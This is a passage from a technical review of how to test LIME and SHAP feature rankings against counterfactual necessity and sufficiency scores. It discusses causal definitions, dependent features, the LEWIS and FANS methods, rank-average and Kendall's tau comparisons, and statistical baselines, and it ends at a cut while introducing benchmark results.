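- The **probability of necessity** is PN = P(y′ if X were set to x′ | x, y). Cause and effect are both present, and PN is the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause.
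- The **probability of sufficiency** is PS = P(y if X were set to x | x′, y′). Cause and effect are both absent, and PS is the chance that adding the cause would produce the effect.

In epidemiology, the probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a sick person who was exposed to a hazard would have stayed healthy without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have become ill if exposed. Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both. The oxygen in a room would explain a house fire if we considered only necessity. A gunshot from 1,000 metres rarely hits, so if we considered only sufficiency, it would not explain the death of a victim it did hit.

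The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency usually cannot be computed from frequencies in data, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the exposure. A researcher can, however, run a classifier on both the original row and a changed copy. The calculation still assumes that changing one feature does not affect the others, though causal versions of the scores relax this assumption.

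Like PN, the forward necessity score starts from a point that has both the feature value and the decision, replaces the value and checks whether the decision changes. The main difference is that the score averages over alternative values, because a feature can have many.

Chowdhury and colleagues present their sufficiency score as a direct calculation of β, but it is closer to PS, because β also counts points that already had the target decision. Suppose a classifier approves 90% of applicants and ignores their shoe size. Setting everyone's shoe size to 42 leaves 90% approved, so β is 0.9 even though shoe size has no effect. The forward sufficiency score for shoe size is 0, because no declined applicant becomes approved.

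Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give a formula that connects the two quantities when adding the cause never removes the effect:

PS = [P(y if X were set to x) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)

The first term in the numerator is β, which is 0.5 for x₁ in the two-feature example. P(y) is 1/36, and P(x′, y′) is 35/36 because a randomly drawn x₁ is almost never exactly 1. The result is 17/35, the same as the forward score.

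When features have only a few values, the forward formula does not exactly match PS. Some points with the opposite decision may already have the reference point's value, so copying it into them changes nothing. PS excludes these points, but the forward formula includes them. The formula therefore corresponds to Pearl's probability of enablement, which requires only that the effect is absent.

The lending rule from earlier, y = I(0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5), shows the difference between the forward score and PS. It declines five of the eight possible applicants. If all five are given a home, only the applicant with a steady income and nothing else is approved, so the forward score is 1/5. PS excludes the two declined applicants who already own homes, so it is 1/3.

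| Feature | β | PS | Forward sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Owns a home | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

PS and enablement are easy to confuse. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, considers a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, each present with probability 1/2. He calculates a probability of sufficiency of 1/3 for each, but he conditions only on there being no fire, which gives the probability of enablement. His definition of PS also conditions on the cause being absent, which gives 1/2. If there is no oxygen, the chance that someone has lit a match is still 1/2, and in those cases adding oxygen starts the fire.

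In slides from 2023, Chowdhury and colleagues described a sufficiency test that starts with both the cause and the effect absent, as PS requires. The later formula no longer requires the cause to be absent, which can change how the features rank. Suppose a classifier declines 100 people, of whom 90 already have a clean credit history. If 8 of the other 10 would be approved if they had one, PS is 0.80 but the forward score is 0.08. Suppose 20 of the 100 have a steady income, and 20 of the other 80 would be approved if they had one. PS for income is then 0.25 and the forward score is 0.20, so credit history ranks above income by PS but below it by the forward score.

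The forward formula also favours continuous features, because few points share exactly the same value. If the points with the opposite decision are spread evenly over five grades, a fifth of them already have the reference's grade, so the score can't exceed 0.8. For an evenly split yes/no feature, the limit is 0.5. Removing from K the points that already have the reference value would correct both problems and give PS.

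Other researchers define the two properties differently, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match. Watson and colleagues measure sufficiency much as β does, but they measure necessity as the share of cases with the decision that also have the feature. Under the lending rule, two of the three approved applicants own a home, so Watson's necessity score for home ownership is 0.67. Only one of those two owners would lose the approval without the home, so PN is 0.5. *Neighbourhood Sampling for Sufficiency and Necessity in XAI* takes its scores from work by Balkir and colleagues and by Galhotra and colleagues. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) propose another formal definition in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*.

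## Features that depend on one another

The forward scores change one feature and leave the rest of the row unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the features as independent, an assumption that lets their method run without a causal model. Features in real tables are seldom independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that in credit scoring, a customer's age, time with the bank and account balance are often highly correlated. Changing only one of these can produce a row that describes no possible customer, and can miss effects that the feature has by changing the others.

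### Rows that could not exist

Someone who started work at 16 can have at most nine years of employment at age 25. Suppose a 25-year-old applicant has six years, and a researcher replaces that value with each of the other whole numbers from 0 to 40. Of these 40 values, the 31 above nine are impossible at that age.

Now take two classifiers. Classifier A approves anyone with at least five years of employment. Classifier B does the same, except that it declines any row with more years of employment than the age allows. They make the same decision about every applicant who could exist, so no amount of testing on real applicants would tell them apart. Their necessity scores for years of employment are still very different:

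| Values tried | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 years | 13% | 90% |
| 0 to 9 years (possible at age 25) | 56% | 56% |

A trained classifier is unlikely to contain a rule like B's, but its output on such rows depends on how that type of model extrapolates, because the training data doesn't determine it. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this in settings where they knew the true relationship between features and outcome. They used methods that shuffle a feature's values between rows, which breaks dependence in the same way. These methods tended to exaggerate the importance of correlated features when applied to trained models, but not when applied to the true relationship.

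*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives two more examples of impossible rows, one with a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic and one with a birth date after graduation.

The drilling data contains such a dependence. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Hydrocarbon Prospect Risking*, Mustafa and AlRegib (2022) used an earlier version with six features. Experts calculate one of these, the final probability of geologic success, from the other five, which are an initial probability, an index of seismic signs of hydrocarbons and scores for data quality. Changing the index but not the final probability therefore produces a prospect that contradicts the experts' procedure. LIME gave the most weight to the final probability and the index, so the problem affects the top of the ranking. Chowdhury and colleagues' later version includes a "calibrated" probability that is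 presumably the same quantity.

The sufficiency score used by Chowdhury and colleagues has some protection against unrealistic rows. They draw the points to be changed from the test set so that the altered rows don't fall too far outside the data. Each new value also comes from a real row, so it can't be out of range. But combining values from two real rows can still produce an impossible one, such as a 22-year-old with a 55-year-old's 30 years of employment.

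Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and years of employment are spread evenly from zero to the maximum for each age. If the new employment values come from an even grid over the whole range, 0 to 44 years, 45% of the altered rows are impossible. Drawing the values from other people in the population reduces this to 21%.

### Effects that pass through other features

Older applicants have had longer to build savings and a credit history. If a classifier uses savings and credit history but not age, both forward scores for age are zero, even though being older would have helped many declined applicants.

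A feature in the table may be related to one that is missing from it. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online retailer that set prices by the customer's distance from competitors' stores. People on low incomes tended to live further away, so they paid more, although the algorithm had no information about income.

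Duplicated information causes a similar failure. The US census data used in many of these studies records education twice, as a category and as a number that recodes it. Patel dropped the second column because it would have split one piece of information between two columns. Suppose a classifier approves anyone with a degree in either column. Changing only one column never reverses an approval, because the other still shows the degree. Both columns therefore get a necessity score of zero, even though education alone decides the outcome.

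### Describing the model or advising a person

The usual reply is that the test measures how the classifier behaves rather than how features relate in the world. The classifier accepts any row, even one for a 25-year-old with 30 years of employment, and its output for that row is a fact about the classifier. If the question is which columns affect the output, holding the other columns fixed is the right experiment, and a score of zero for an unused feature is correct.

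This is a good defence when an engineer is debugging a model. Data-entry errors produce impossible rows, and the engineer may want to know whether one mistyped field could reverse a decision. A high score for a feature that should be irrelevant is also worth investigating, even if some of the rows used to calculate it are unrealistic.

This defence is weak when the user is a declined applicant. Applicants can't add years of employment without getting older, and the changes they can make have further effects. In a companion paper, *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021), Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi generated advice for 1,000 declined applicants in synthetic credit data. The easiest advice to follow was to improve credit history, because this also improved other features. An earlier method, which assumes that features are independent, produced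 advice to improve several things, such as savings, housing and credit limit.

The defence is also weak for auditing. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) describes attacks in which an algorithm makes unfair predictions for observed rows but is rated fair because of its predictions for synthetic ones. An auditor cares about the decisions that real people get, so the function's behaviour on other inputs is of little use.

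SHAP has the same ambiguity, and Patel summarises the debate as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while conditional SHAP fills them in from rows that match the known ones. Suppose a classifier outputs x₁, which is 1 for half of all rows and 0 for the rest, and x₂ always equals x₁. For a row where both are 1, interventional SHAP gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁.

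The forward necessity score for x₂ is zero, so conditional SHAP would fail a forward test here because it reflects the dependence between features in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting interventional SHAP by default for tree-based models, and discussing the conditional version when the dependence is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. Interventional SHAP and the forward scores both assume that features are independent, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption is harmless.

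### LEWIS: scores on a causal graph

LEWIS, the system that Galhotra and colleagues built, allows a change in one feature to affect others. It uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first directly influences the second. Let o be the favourable decision and o′ the unfavourable one, and let x be a higher value of feature X and x′ a lower one. For people who share the attributes k, LEWIS defines three scores:

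- **Necessity:** Pr(o′ if X were set to x′ | x, o, k). This is Pearl's probability of necessity within the group: the chance that the lower value would have reversed a favourable decision.
- **Sufficiency:** Pr(o if X were set to x | x′, o′, k). This is his probability of sufficiency: the chance that the higher value would have reversed an unfavourable decision.
- **Necessity and sufficiency:** Pr(o if X were set to x, and o′ if X were set to x′ | k). This is the chance that the decision follows X both ways.

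The scores describe the whole population when k is empty and one person when k contains every attribute. A feature's score is the maximum over all pairs of its values, whereas the forward scores are averages.

Calculating these probabilities exactly would require the equations that link the features, which are rarely known. Galhotra and colleagues prove that past inputs and decisions are enough under two further assumptions. One is monotonicity, which means that raising X never turns a favourable decision into an unfavourable one. The other is that the graph identifies a set of features C that accounts for any common causes linking X to the classifier's inputs (Pearl's "backdoor criterion"). The sufficiency score is then

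(A − B) / (1 − B)

Here B is the approval rate among people in the group who have the lower value, and A is the rate expected if they had the higher value instead. To estimate A, LEWIS computes the approval rate among people with the higher value for each combination of values of C. It then averages these rates, weighting each combination by how common it is among people with the lower value.

Suppose a classifier approves applicants who have savings, rejects those who don't, and ignores credit history. Of the applicants with a good history, 70% have savings, compared with 20% of those with a bad one. The forward scores for history are zero. If a good history helps people to save, and nothing else connects the two, LEWIS gives history a sufficiency of (0.7 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.63 and a necessity of (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.71.

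But age could explain the same percentages. Suppose 80% of people over 40 and 10% of younger people have savings, regardless of their history. Suppose also that six-sevenths of people with a good history are over 40, compared with one-seventh of those with a bad one. Once C includes age, both scores fall to zero. The classifier and the overall percentages are the same in both cases, so the difference in scores comes entirely from the graph.

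If monotonicity is doubtful, LEWIS can still give bounds. In the version without age, the combined score is 0.5 under monotonicity and between 0.5 and 0.7 without it.

#### What Galhotra and colleagues found

The LEWIS paper tests its method on four real datasets, taking the causal graphs for three of them from earlier research. In the German credit data, an applicant's checking account status and credit history had sufficiency scores close to 1 but low necessity scores. The paper's explanation is that several features favour good credit, so losing one rarely overturns an approval. In the census data, age was highly necessary for a high-income prediction but not very sufficient.

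No true scores exist for these datasets, so Galhotra and colleagues judged the results by intuition and earlier studies. The stronger evidence comes from 10,000 synthetic credit records, for which they could calculate the true scores. LEWIS's estimates were consistently close to those scores. SHAP scored age and sex near zero because in these records they affect the output only through account status and savings. This correctly describes a function that doesn't use age or sex directly, though Galhotra and colleagues count it against SHAP.

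They also deliberately violated the monotonicity assumption. The estimates stayed within 5% of the truth and the feature ranking did not change as long as raising the feature would have reversed fewer than 25% of the favourable decisions among people with the lower value.

#### What LEWIS needs

Chowdhury and colleagues object that LEWIS is of little use for tables with many features, because a causal graph is hard to obtain for them, especially without domain knowledge. Galhotra and colleagues answer that the graph need not be perfect, and that other explanation methods also make causal assumptions, such as independence, without stating them. Both points are fair, but the age example shows that leaving out a single common cause can produce a large score where there should be none.

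Without a causal graph, LEWIS assumes monotonicity and no common causes. It then measures the correlation between a feature and the decision among similar people, so it can credit a feature that has no effect on the decision.

The proofs also don't cover a context k that includes features X influences, so a score for one person, with every other attribute in k, has the guarantee only if X influences none of them. LEWIS never runs the classifier on impossible rows, but its formula can still require estimates for them. If C includes age and X is years of employment, the average may require the approval rate for 22-year-olds with 30 years of employment. No such people exist, so the regression that supplies the estimate has to extrapolate.

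### FANS: resampling observed data

FANS needs no graph of how the features influence one another. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, score a set of features, s, by starting from observed inputs that resemble the one they want to explain. Their sufficiency calculation has two stages:

1. **Factual stage.** Give each observed input a weight. The weight is larger if the input is close to the target on the features outside s, and if perturbing those outside features barely changes the prediction. Then draw a sample using the weights. This approximates the distribution of inputs for which perturbing the other features makes no difference.
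2. **Intervention stage.** Perturb s in the sampled inputs instead, and record how often the prediction changes by more than a threshold.

The necessity calculation samples inputs that are close to the target on s and whose predictions change when s is perturbed. It then perturbs the other features and records how often the prediction stays the same. FANS combines this result with the sufficiency result into one probability of necessity and sufficiency, weighting each by how common its starting condition is.

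Necessity and sufficiency in FANS don't match the forward scores of the same names. In FANS, the cause is the act of perturbing a feature, not the feature's value. Sufficiency in FANS is the chance that perturbing s changes the prediction, which is close to necessity in the forward method.

Chen and colleagues compared FANS with other attribution methods on three image datasets and three graph datasets. On the image datasets, its infidelity (the error in using attributions to predict how the output changes) was 26% to 47% lower than the next best method's. On Citeseer, a network of research papers, removing the features it selected changed 76% of predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method. However, another method was more stable on one image dataset, and two found more of the known explanation in a synthetic graph. Removing the resampling step from FANS made its explanations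 of two citation networks less faithful to the model.

FANS was not tested on tables. It also only partly avoids unrealistic inputs. The sampled inputs are real, but a perturbation then replaces each chosen feature, with probability one half, by a baseline value, so the inputs given to the model may not be realistic. The baseline was random noise for images and zero for graphs.

For tabular data, a researcher could resample the replacement values from similar rows. To test a 25-year-old's years of employment, they would draw values from applicants of about the same age instead of the whole population. This would avoid most impossible rows, but it would still miss effects that pass through other features.

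### Evidence that unrealistic inputs distort explanations

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how often common ways of perturbing a row break physical limits. The test used five numeric features from the census data and 5,000 altered rows for each of 250 people. Adding independent random noise to each feature produced a negative age, negative capital gain, negative capital loss or impossible number of working hours in 72.86% of rows. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.20%.

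The rate is so high mainly because most people have no capital gains or losses. Symmetric noise makes each of these features negative half the time, so for someone with zeros in both, three-quarters of the rows are invalid. Burger's figures show that preserving correlations is not enough to make a row valid. They don't measure how often forward counterfactuals are impossible, because forward counterfactuals would avoid these negative values if the researcher kept each feature within its observed range.

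In another experiment, Burger kept a random forest fixed and varied how LIME drew the altered rows used to fit its models. The coefficients changed, but the fitted models' accuracy in reproducing the forest's predictions on held-out rows did not change as much. A user therefore could not tell which coefficients to trust by checking the fit.

Unrealistic inputs can also push predictions consistently in one direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of brain scans and found that a tumour-detection model tended to predict "healthy" even with the tumour still visible. They corrected this by fitting a linear adjustment to the model's outputs, so that its predictions on masked inputs matched those on the originals. After the correction, the top features from LIME and SHAP were better at preserving the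 model's confidence by themselves. That result is for scans, though the correction also reduced the bias in tabular models.

The same correction would be unsuitable for a necessity score. It trains the adjusted model to keep its original prediction when features are replaced, so it would tend to suppress the decision changes that the score counts.

Dependence between features can make rankings unstable even when every input is realistic. If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and retraining it with a new random seed may change which one it uses. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that SHAP rankings were unstable in this way on 68% of 77 public datasets. A forward score would also change with retraining, because it describes one trained model.

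### Choosing between the approaches

The forward scores are reasonable if the features are nearly independent, or if the question is only how the function behaves. They are also the fairest match for LIME and the usual form of SHAP, which vary features independently too. Researchers can check how much the independence assumption matters by listing known rules, such as the limit on years of employment at each age, and counting the altered rows that break them. If dropping those rows changes the order of the features, the original scores are not a sound basis for judging a ranking.

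When one column is calculated from others, a simple remedy is to change the inputs and recalculate that column. In the drilling data, this would mean updating the final probability of success whenever the seismic index changes. Duplicate columns should change together.

Resampling suits tables with strong correlations, no agreed causal graph and plenty of data. It needs enough similar rows to supply replacement values, and these are hard to find with 35 features and a few hundred prospects. It also can't test a feature that the others determine completely, because every matching row has the same value. FANS would first need to be tested on tables.

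LEWIS is the best of the three for advising applicants or studying indirect discrimination, provided that experts can defend the graph and the data represents the population. If the experts disagree about an arrow or a common cause, the researcher should calculate the scores under each version of the graph. If credit history scores 0.63 under one graph and zero under another, the data isn't enough to justify telling an applicant to improve it.

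## Comparing a LIME or SHAP ranking with the scores

A global score describes a feature across many data points, but LIME and SHAP rank the features separately for each data point. To test the rankings against the scores, a researcher needs a rule for matching them, and the choice of rule can affect whether an explainer passes the test.

### The rank-average test

Chowdhury and colleagues group the scores by rank:

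1. Compute the global necessity score of every feature.
2. Explain every test point with LIME or SHAP, and rank the features at each point.
3. For a given rank k, note which feature holds it at each point and look up that feature's global score.
4. Average these scores over the test points to get the rank average for k.
5. Check that the rank averages fall from rank 1 downwards.

They repeat the procedure with sufficiency scores. As a formula, the rank average is

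A(k) = Σⱼ pⱼ(k) × Γⱼ

where pⱼ(k) is the share of test points at which feature j holds rank k, and Γⱼ is the feature's global score.

Suppose the global necessity scores are 0.6 for income, 0.4 for loan size and 0.1 for age, and LIME explains the predictions for five applicants. The table shows how often LIME gives each feature each rank.

| Rank | Income | Loan size | Age | Rank average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
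| 1 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |

LIME passes because the average scores fall from each rank to the next. The averages add up to 1.1, the same total as the global scores, because each feature holds one rank for each applicant. Different rankings would only redistribute this total among the ranks. The steepest possible fall is from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.1, which occurs only if the features are in the same order for every applicant.

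Chowdhury and colleagues compare the features ranked 1, 2 and 3 with the rest, but in Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' corresponding benchmark, the search may change all the remaining features at once. Changing that many features can easily reverse more decisions than changing the top feature does, even if the ranking is right.

Chowdhury and colleagues hypothesize that important features should be "proportionately" necessary and sufficient, but true proportionality would be much harder to achieve than the right order. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, used LIME and SHAP to explain models that predict house prices and wine quality, then shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount. The top-ranked feature moved the prediction no more than the bottom-ranked one in 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the dataset and explainer. They also compared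 the ratio of the top two features' effects with the ratio of their attributions. The ratios differed by more than a set tolerance in 33% to 70% of cases.

### Local scores or global scores

Chowdhury and colleagues look up global scores in their diagram of the procedure and in their 2023 slides, but their written description could also mean local scores. They write that they apply the necessity and sufficiency formulas to the k-th feature in the explanation of a particular data point, which suggests scoring that feature at that point. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues use local scores, testing at each point the feature that LIME or SHAP ranked k-th there.

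The two versions can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a classifier has two features, A and B, and two groups of data points:

| Group | Local necessity of A | Local necessity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of points | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 40% of points | 0 | 0.9 |
| Global score | 0.12 | 0.42 |

An explainer that ranks the features correctly at every point puts A first in the larger group and B first in the smaller one. With local scores, the features it ranks first average 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48 and those it ranks second average 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, so it passes easily. With global scores, the averages are 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.24 and 0.6 × 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.30, so the same explainer appears to fail.

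Other explainers fare just as oddly:

| Explainer | Points ranked correctly | Local rank averages | Global rank averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.48, 0.06 | 0.24, 0.30 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0.06, 0.48 | 0.30, 0.24 |
| Always puts B first | 40% | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.42, 0.12 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.27, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.27 |

With global scores, the explainer that ranks the features incorrectly for every data point passes, and the one that ignores the data point and always ranks B above A does best.

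With two features, the global gap between rank 1 and rank 2 is (2q − 1)(Γ_A − Γ_B), where q is the share of points at which the explainer puts A first. Even a perfect explainer therefore fails, with a negative gap, when one feature is more necessary at most points but the other is more necessary on average. This can happen if a feature rarely matters but is decisive when it does. It could explain any result where second-ranked features look more necessary than first-ranked ones, as they sometimes do in the drilling results.

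Global rank averages depend only on how often each feature holds each rank, so shuffling the explanations among applicants would not change them. The local averages would change, and over many shuffles they would average out to the global ones. The difference between the local and global averages therefore measures how well the explainer adapts its ranking to the individual point. At rank 1, this difference is 0.24 for the perfect explainer and zero for the explainer that always puts B first.

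Local scores are better for testing explanations of individual decisions. They need no extra model calls, because the global scores are averages of them. For sufficiency, the explained point serves as the reference point. Local scores are noisier, especially for yes/no features, but averaging over many points reduces the noise. Global rank averages are useful for testing whether the features that an explainer tends to rank highly are the ones that tend to be necessary.

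### Correlating whole rankings with Kendall's tau

Even with local scores, rank averages give more weight to points with large scores. The explainer that always puts B first ranks most points wrongly, but its rank-1 average is 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.48, because it is right about the points where the features' scores differ most.

Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, object that testing only the top three features against the rest ignores the relative order of most features. Instead, they rank all the features for each test point, once by attribution and once by necessity or sufficiency. They then compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings and average it over the points.

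Kendall's tau counts pairs of features. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and M features,

τ = (C − D) / [M(M − 1)/2]

The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Take one applicant:

| Feature | Size of attribution | Local necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.30 |
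| Loan size | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Credit history | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The four features form six pairs, and the rankings disagree only on the order of income and loan size, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which uses the squared differences between ranks, is 0.80 for the same rankings, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's tau for individual explanations because it is more sensitive to swaps between nearby features.

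In the earlier two-feature example, tau is 1 at every point for the perfect explainer. For the explainer that always puts B first, tau is 1 at 40% of points and −1 at the other 60%, so it averages −0.2. The negative average correctly shows that this explainer is usually wrong, but tau doesn't measure how much the errors matter.

A mistake at the top of the ranking also lowers tau by the same amount as one at the bottom. With 35 features there are 595 pairs, so swapping the top two features lowers tau only from 1 to 0.997. If most of the 35 features barely affect the classifier, tau mainly measures whether the explainer orders the unimportant ones correctly. Someone who will read only the top three features would learn more from the local rank averages.

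Tau varies more from point to point when there are few features. Swapping two adjacent features in a ranking changes tau by 0.095 with 7 features but by 0.007 with 24. Pawar and colleagues observed that tau varied much more on a diabetes dataset with 7 features than on a cervical cancer dataset with 24.

### Comparing the result with a random ranking

A random ranking puts each of the M features at rank k equally often, so every rank average equals the mean of the scores:

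A(k) = (1/M) Σⱼ Γⱼ

In the example with five applicants, all three rank averages would be about 0.37. The baseline for LIME's averages of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.26 is this value, not zero.

In a finite sample, the average scores for random rankings vary around the line and sometimes decrease from each rank to the next by chance. The probability of this is one in six for three ranks and one in 5,040 for seven, so passing a three-rank test is weak evidence by itself. But a test that requires a strict decrease over 35 ranks could fail a good explainer for misordering two features with nearly equal scores.

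For tau, the random baseline is an average of zero. At a single point, the standard deviation is

√[2(2M + 5) / (9M(M − 1))]

This is 0.32 for 7 features and 0.12 for 35, so a tau of 0.3 for one applicant means little with 7 features.

Spieker and colleagues include such a baseline. They measured the Spearman correlation between the size of each attribution and the size of the change in the prediction. On the housing data, it averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. On the wine data, it averaged only 0.29 and 0.31. Random attributions scored about zero, so even the wine rankings contained some information.

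An explainer can beat a random ranking just by identifying which features matter in general. Shuffling explanations among individuals gives a stricter baseline for local scores, because it keeps the explainer's overall pattern of rankings and removes only the match between each explanation and its individual. This baseline matters most when an explainer ranks the same feature first for nearly everyone. In Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues' lending data, LIME ranked loan grade first for 98% of test points. Shuffling those explanations would barely change the average score of the top-ranked feature, so a high average would be little evidence that LIME had explained the individual decisions.

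### How uncertain the comparison is

Chowdhury and colleagues describe neither a random baseline nor confidence intervals for their rank averages, which come from 101 test points. A bootstrap would supply the intervals:

1. Draw 101 points at random from the test set, with replacement.
2. Recompute the scores, the rank averages and the gap between each rank and the next.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
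4. Take the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

If the interval for a gap includes zero, the data isn't enough to determine the order of those two ranks. The gap needs its own interval because the averages for ranks 1 and 2 come from the same points, so their errors are related. Spieker and colleagues report 95% bootstrap intervals because they tested only 50 inputs per dataset.

A bootstrap interval can't correct a badly chosen measure. In the two-feature example, the global gap for the perfect explainer is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06. With 1,000 test points, the interval would run from about −0.07 to −0.05, so the researcher would confidently reach the wrong conclusion about the explainer.

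Resampling the test points also does not account for randomness in the explainer's own sampling. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents a test of which ranks are reliable. The test estimates the sampling error of each attribution, checks whether the top feature is significantly ahead of all the others, and then moves down the ranking until a check fails. The paper applies it to SHAP explanations of a neural network trained on German credit data with 20 features. At the 5% significance level, more than a quarter of the inputs had no verified ranks, and the median number of verified ranks was one.

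This is compatible with the high correlations Patel found between repeated runs, because neighbouring features can swap while the correlation over the whole ranking stays high. Such swaps make an explainer look worse. If noise swaps the top two features at a fraction e of points, regardless of their scores, the gap between the average scores of the top two ranks is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With swaps at 20% of points, a gap of 0.10 becomes 0.06.

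Using more samples per explanation reduces the sampling noise in the attributions, as does averaging them over several runs of each explanation. By Goldwasser and Hooker's formula, halving the difference between two attributions quadruples the number of samples needed to separate them. Without more samples or averaging, the bootstrap should rerun the explainer for each resampled point, so that the interval reflects this noise.

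Retraining the classifier is another source of variation, and whether to include it depends on the claim. A bank that wants to know whether SHAP explains its current model needs to test only that model. A researcher who claims that SHAP works better than LIME for random forests should train several forests and repeat the comparison on each.

### Ties

LIME often produces ties because by default its linear model uses only a limited number of features. If the limit is 10 and the table has 35 features, the other 25 all get an attribution of zero. A program that sorts them may leave them in column order, so rearranging the columns changes the rank averages.

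A fairer rule shares the tied ranks equally. If three features tie for ranks 4 to 6, each of those ranks gets the mean of the three features' scores. This keeps the total unchanged and removes the effect of column order.

Necessity scores also tie, most often at zero. Suppose that neither credit history nor age could reverse the decision in the earlier example, so both have a necessity of 0. That pair is now neither concordant nor discordant, and tau drops to (4 − 1)/6 = 0.50. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties:

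τ_b = (C − D) / √[(n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)]

Here n₀ is the total number of pairs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. The example gives 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, recommends tau-b for rankings with ties because the unadjusted version can understate the correlation. The two versions are identical when there are no ties. Tau-b is also the default in the Python library SciPy.

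Tau-b is undefined if every feature has the same score. For an applicant so strong that no single change would lead to a refusal, every necessity score is zero, so there is no ranking to compare. Leaving out such applicants restricts the test to less secure decisions, so researchers should report how many they excluded.

The comparison also needs a rule for features with nearly equal attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* proposes training several models and dividing the average difference between two features' attributions by its standard error. If the ratio is below 1.96, the order of the two features is unreliable. A researcher studying a single model could apply the same check to repeated runs of the explainer and treat any pair that fails it as tied.

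### Absolute or signed attributions

Pawar and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of their attributions because they take a larger magnitude to mean a stronger influence on the prediction. This is the usual choice, but it can cause failures unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

Suppose a classifier approves applicants when

income − 0.6 × debt + 0.2 × tenure ≥ 0.5

where tenure is time in the current job and all three features run from 0 to 1. An applicant with the maximum value of each scores 0.6 and is approved. The SHAP values below explain the score, against a background in which each feature averages 0.5. Necessity is the chance that redrawing the feature evenly from its range leads to a refusal.

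| Feature | SHAP value | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| Debt | −0.3 | 0 |
| Tenure | +0.1 | 0.5 |

Debt ranks second by absolute value, but this applicant was approved despite having the maximum debt, so any change to it would only make approval safer. The necessity scores in rank order are 0.9, 0 and 0.5, so SHAP appears to fail, with a tau of 0.33. Ranking by signed value gives income, tenure, debt, and a tau of 1. Debt's sufficiency is also 0, since giving a declined applicant the maximum debt can't get them approved.

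Signed rankings suit a test of what supports the decision, while absolute rankings show which features influence the output in either direction. The signs have to refer to the decision each person received. If the attributions explain the probability of approval, a researcher must reverse the signs for declined applicants, or the features that counted most against those applicants will come last.

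Goldwasser and Hooker list several ways to turn LIME's output into a ranking, including multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value and using the order in which features enter the linear model. These methods can rank the same applicant's features differently, so a researcher who reports that "LIME failed" needs to specify which one they tested.

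## Results on income, credit and hospital data with searched counterfactuals

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2021, using searched counterfactuals to check the top three features from LIME and SHAP. Changing one of these features alone often failed to produce the requested counterfactuals, and holding one fixed almost never prevented the search from finding them. But necessity mostly fell from one rank to the next, as it should if the rankings are right, which partly supports LIME and SHAP.

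### The datasets and the comparison

| Dataset | Features | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income (1994 US census) | 8 | Whether a person earns over $50,000 |
| LendingClub (loans from 2007 to 2011) | 8 | Whether a borrower repays |
| German-Credit | 20 | Whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk |
| HospitalTriage | 222 | Whether a hospital admits an emergency patient |

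For each dataset, they computed search-based necessity and sufficiency scores for each of the top three features at 200 test points, requesting 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8 counterfactuals per point. The benchmark for necessity was a search that could change all the features outside the top three at once.

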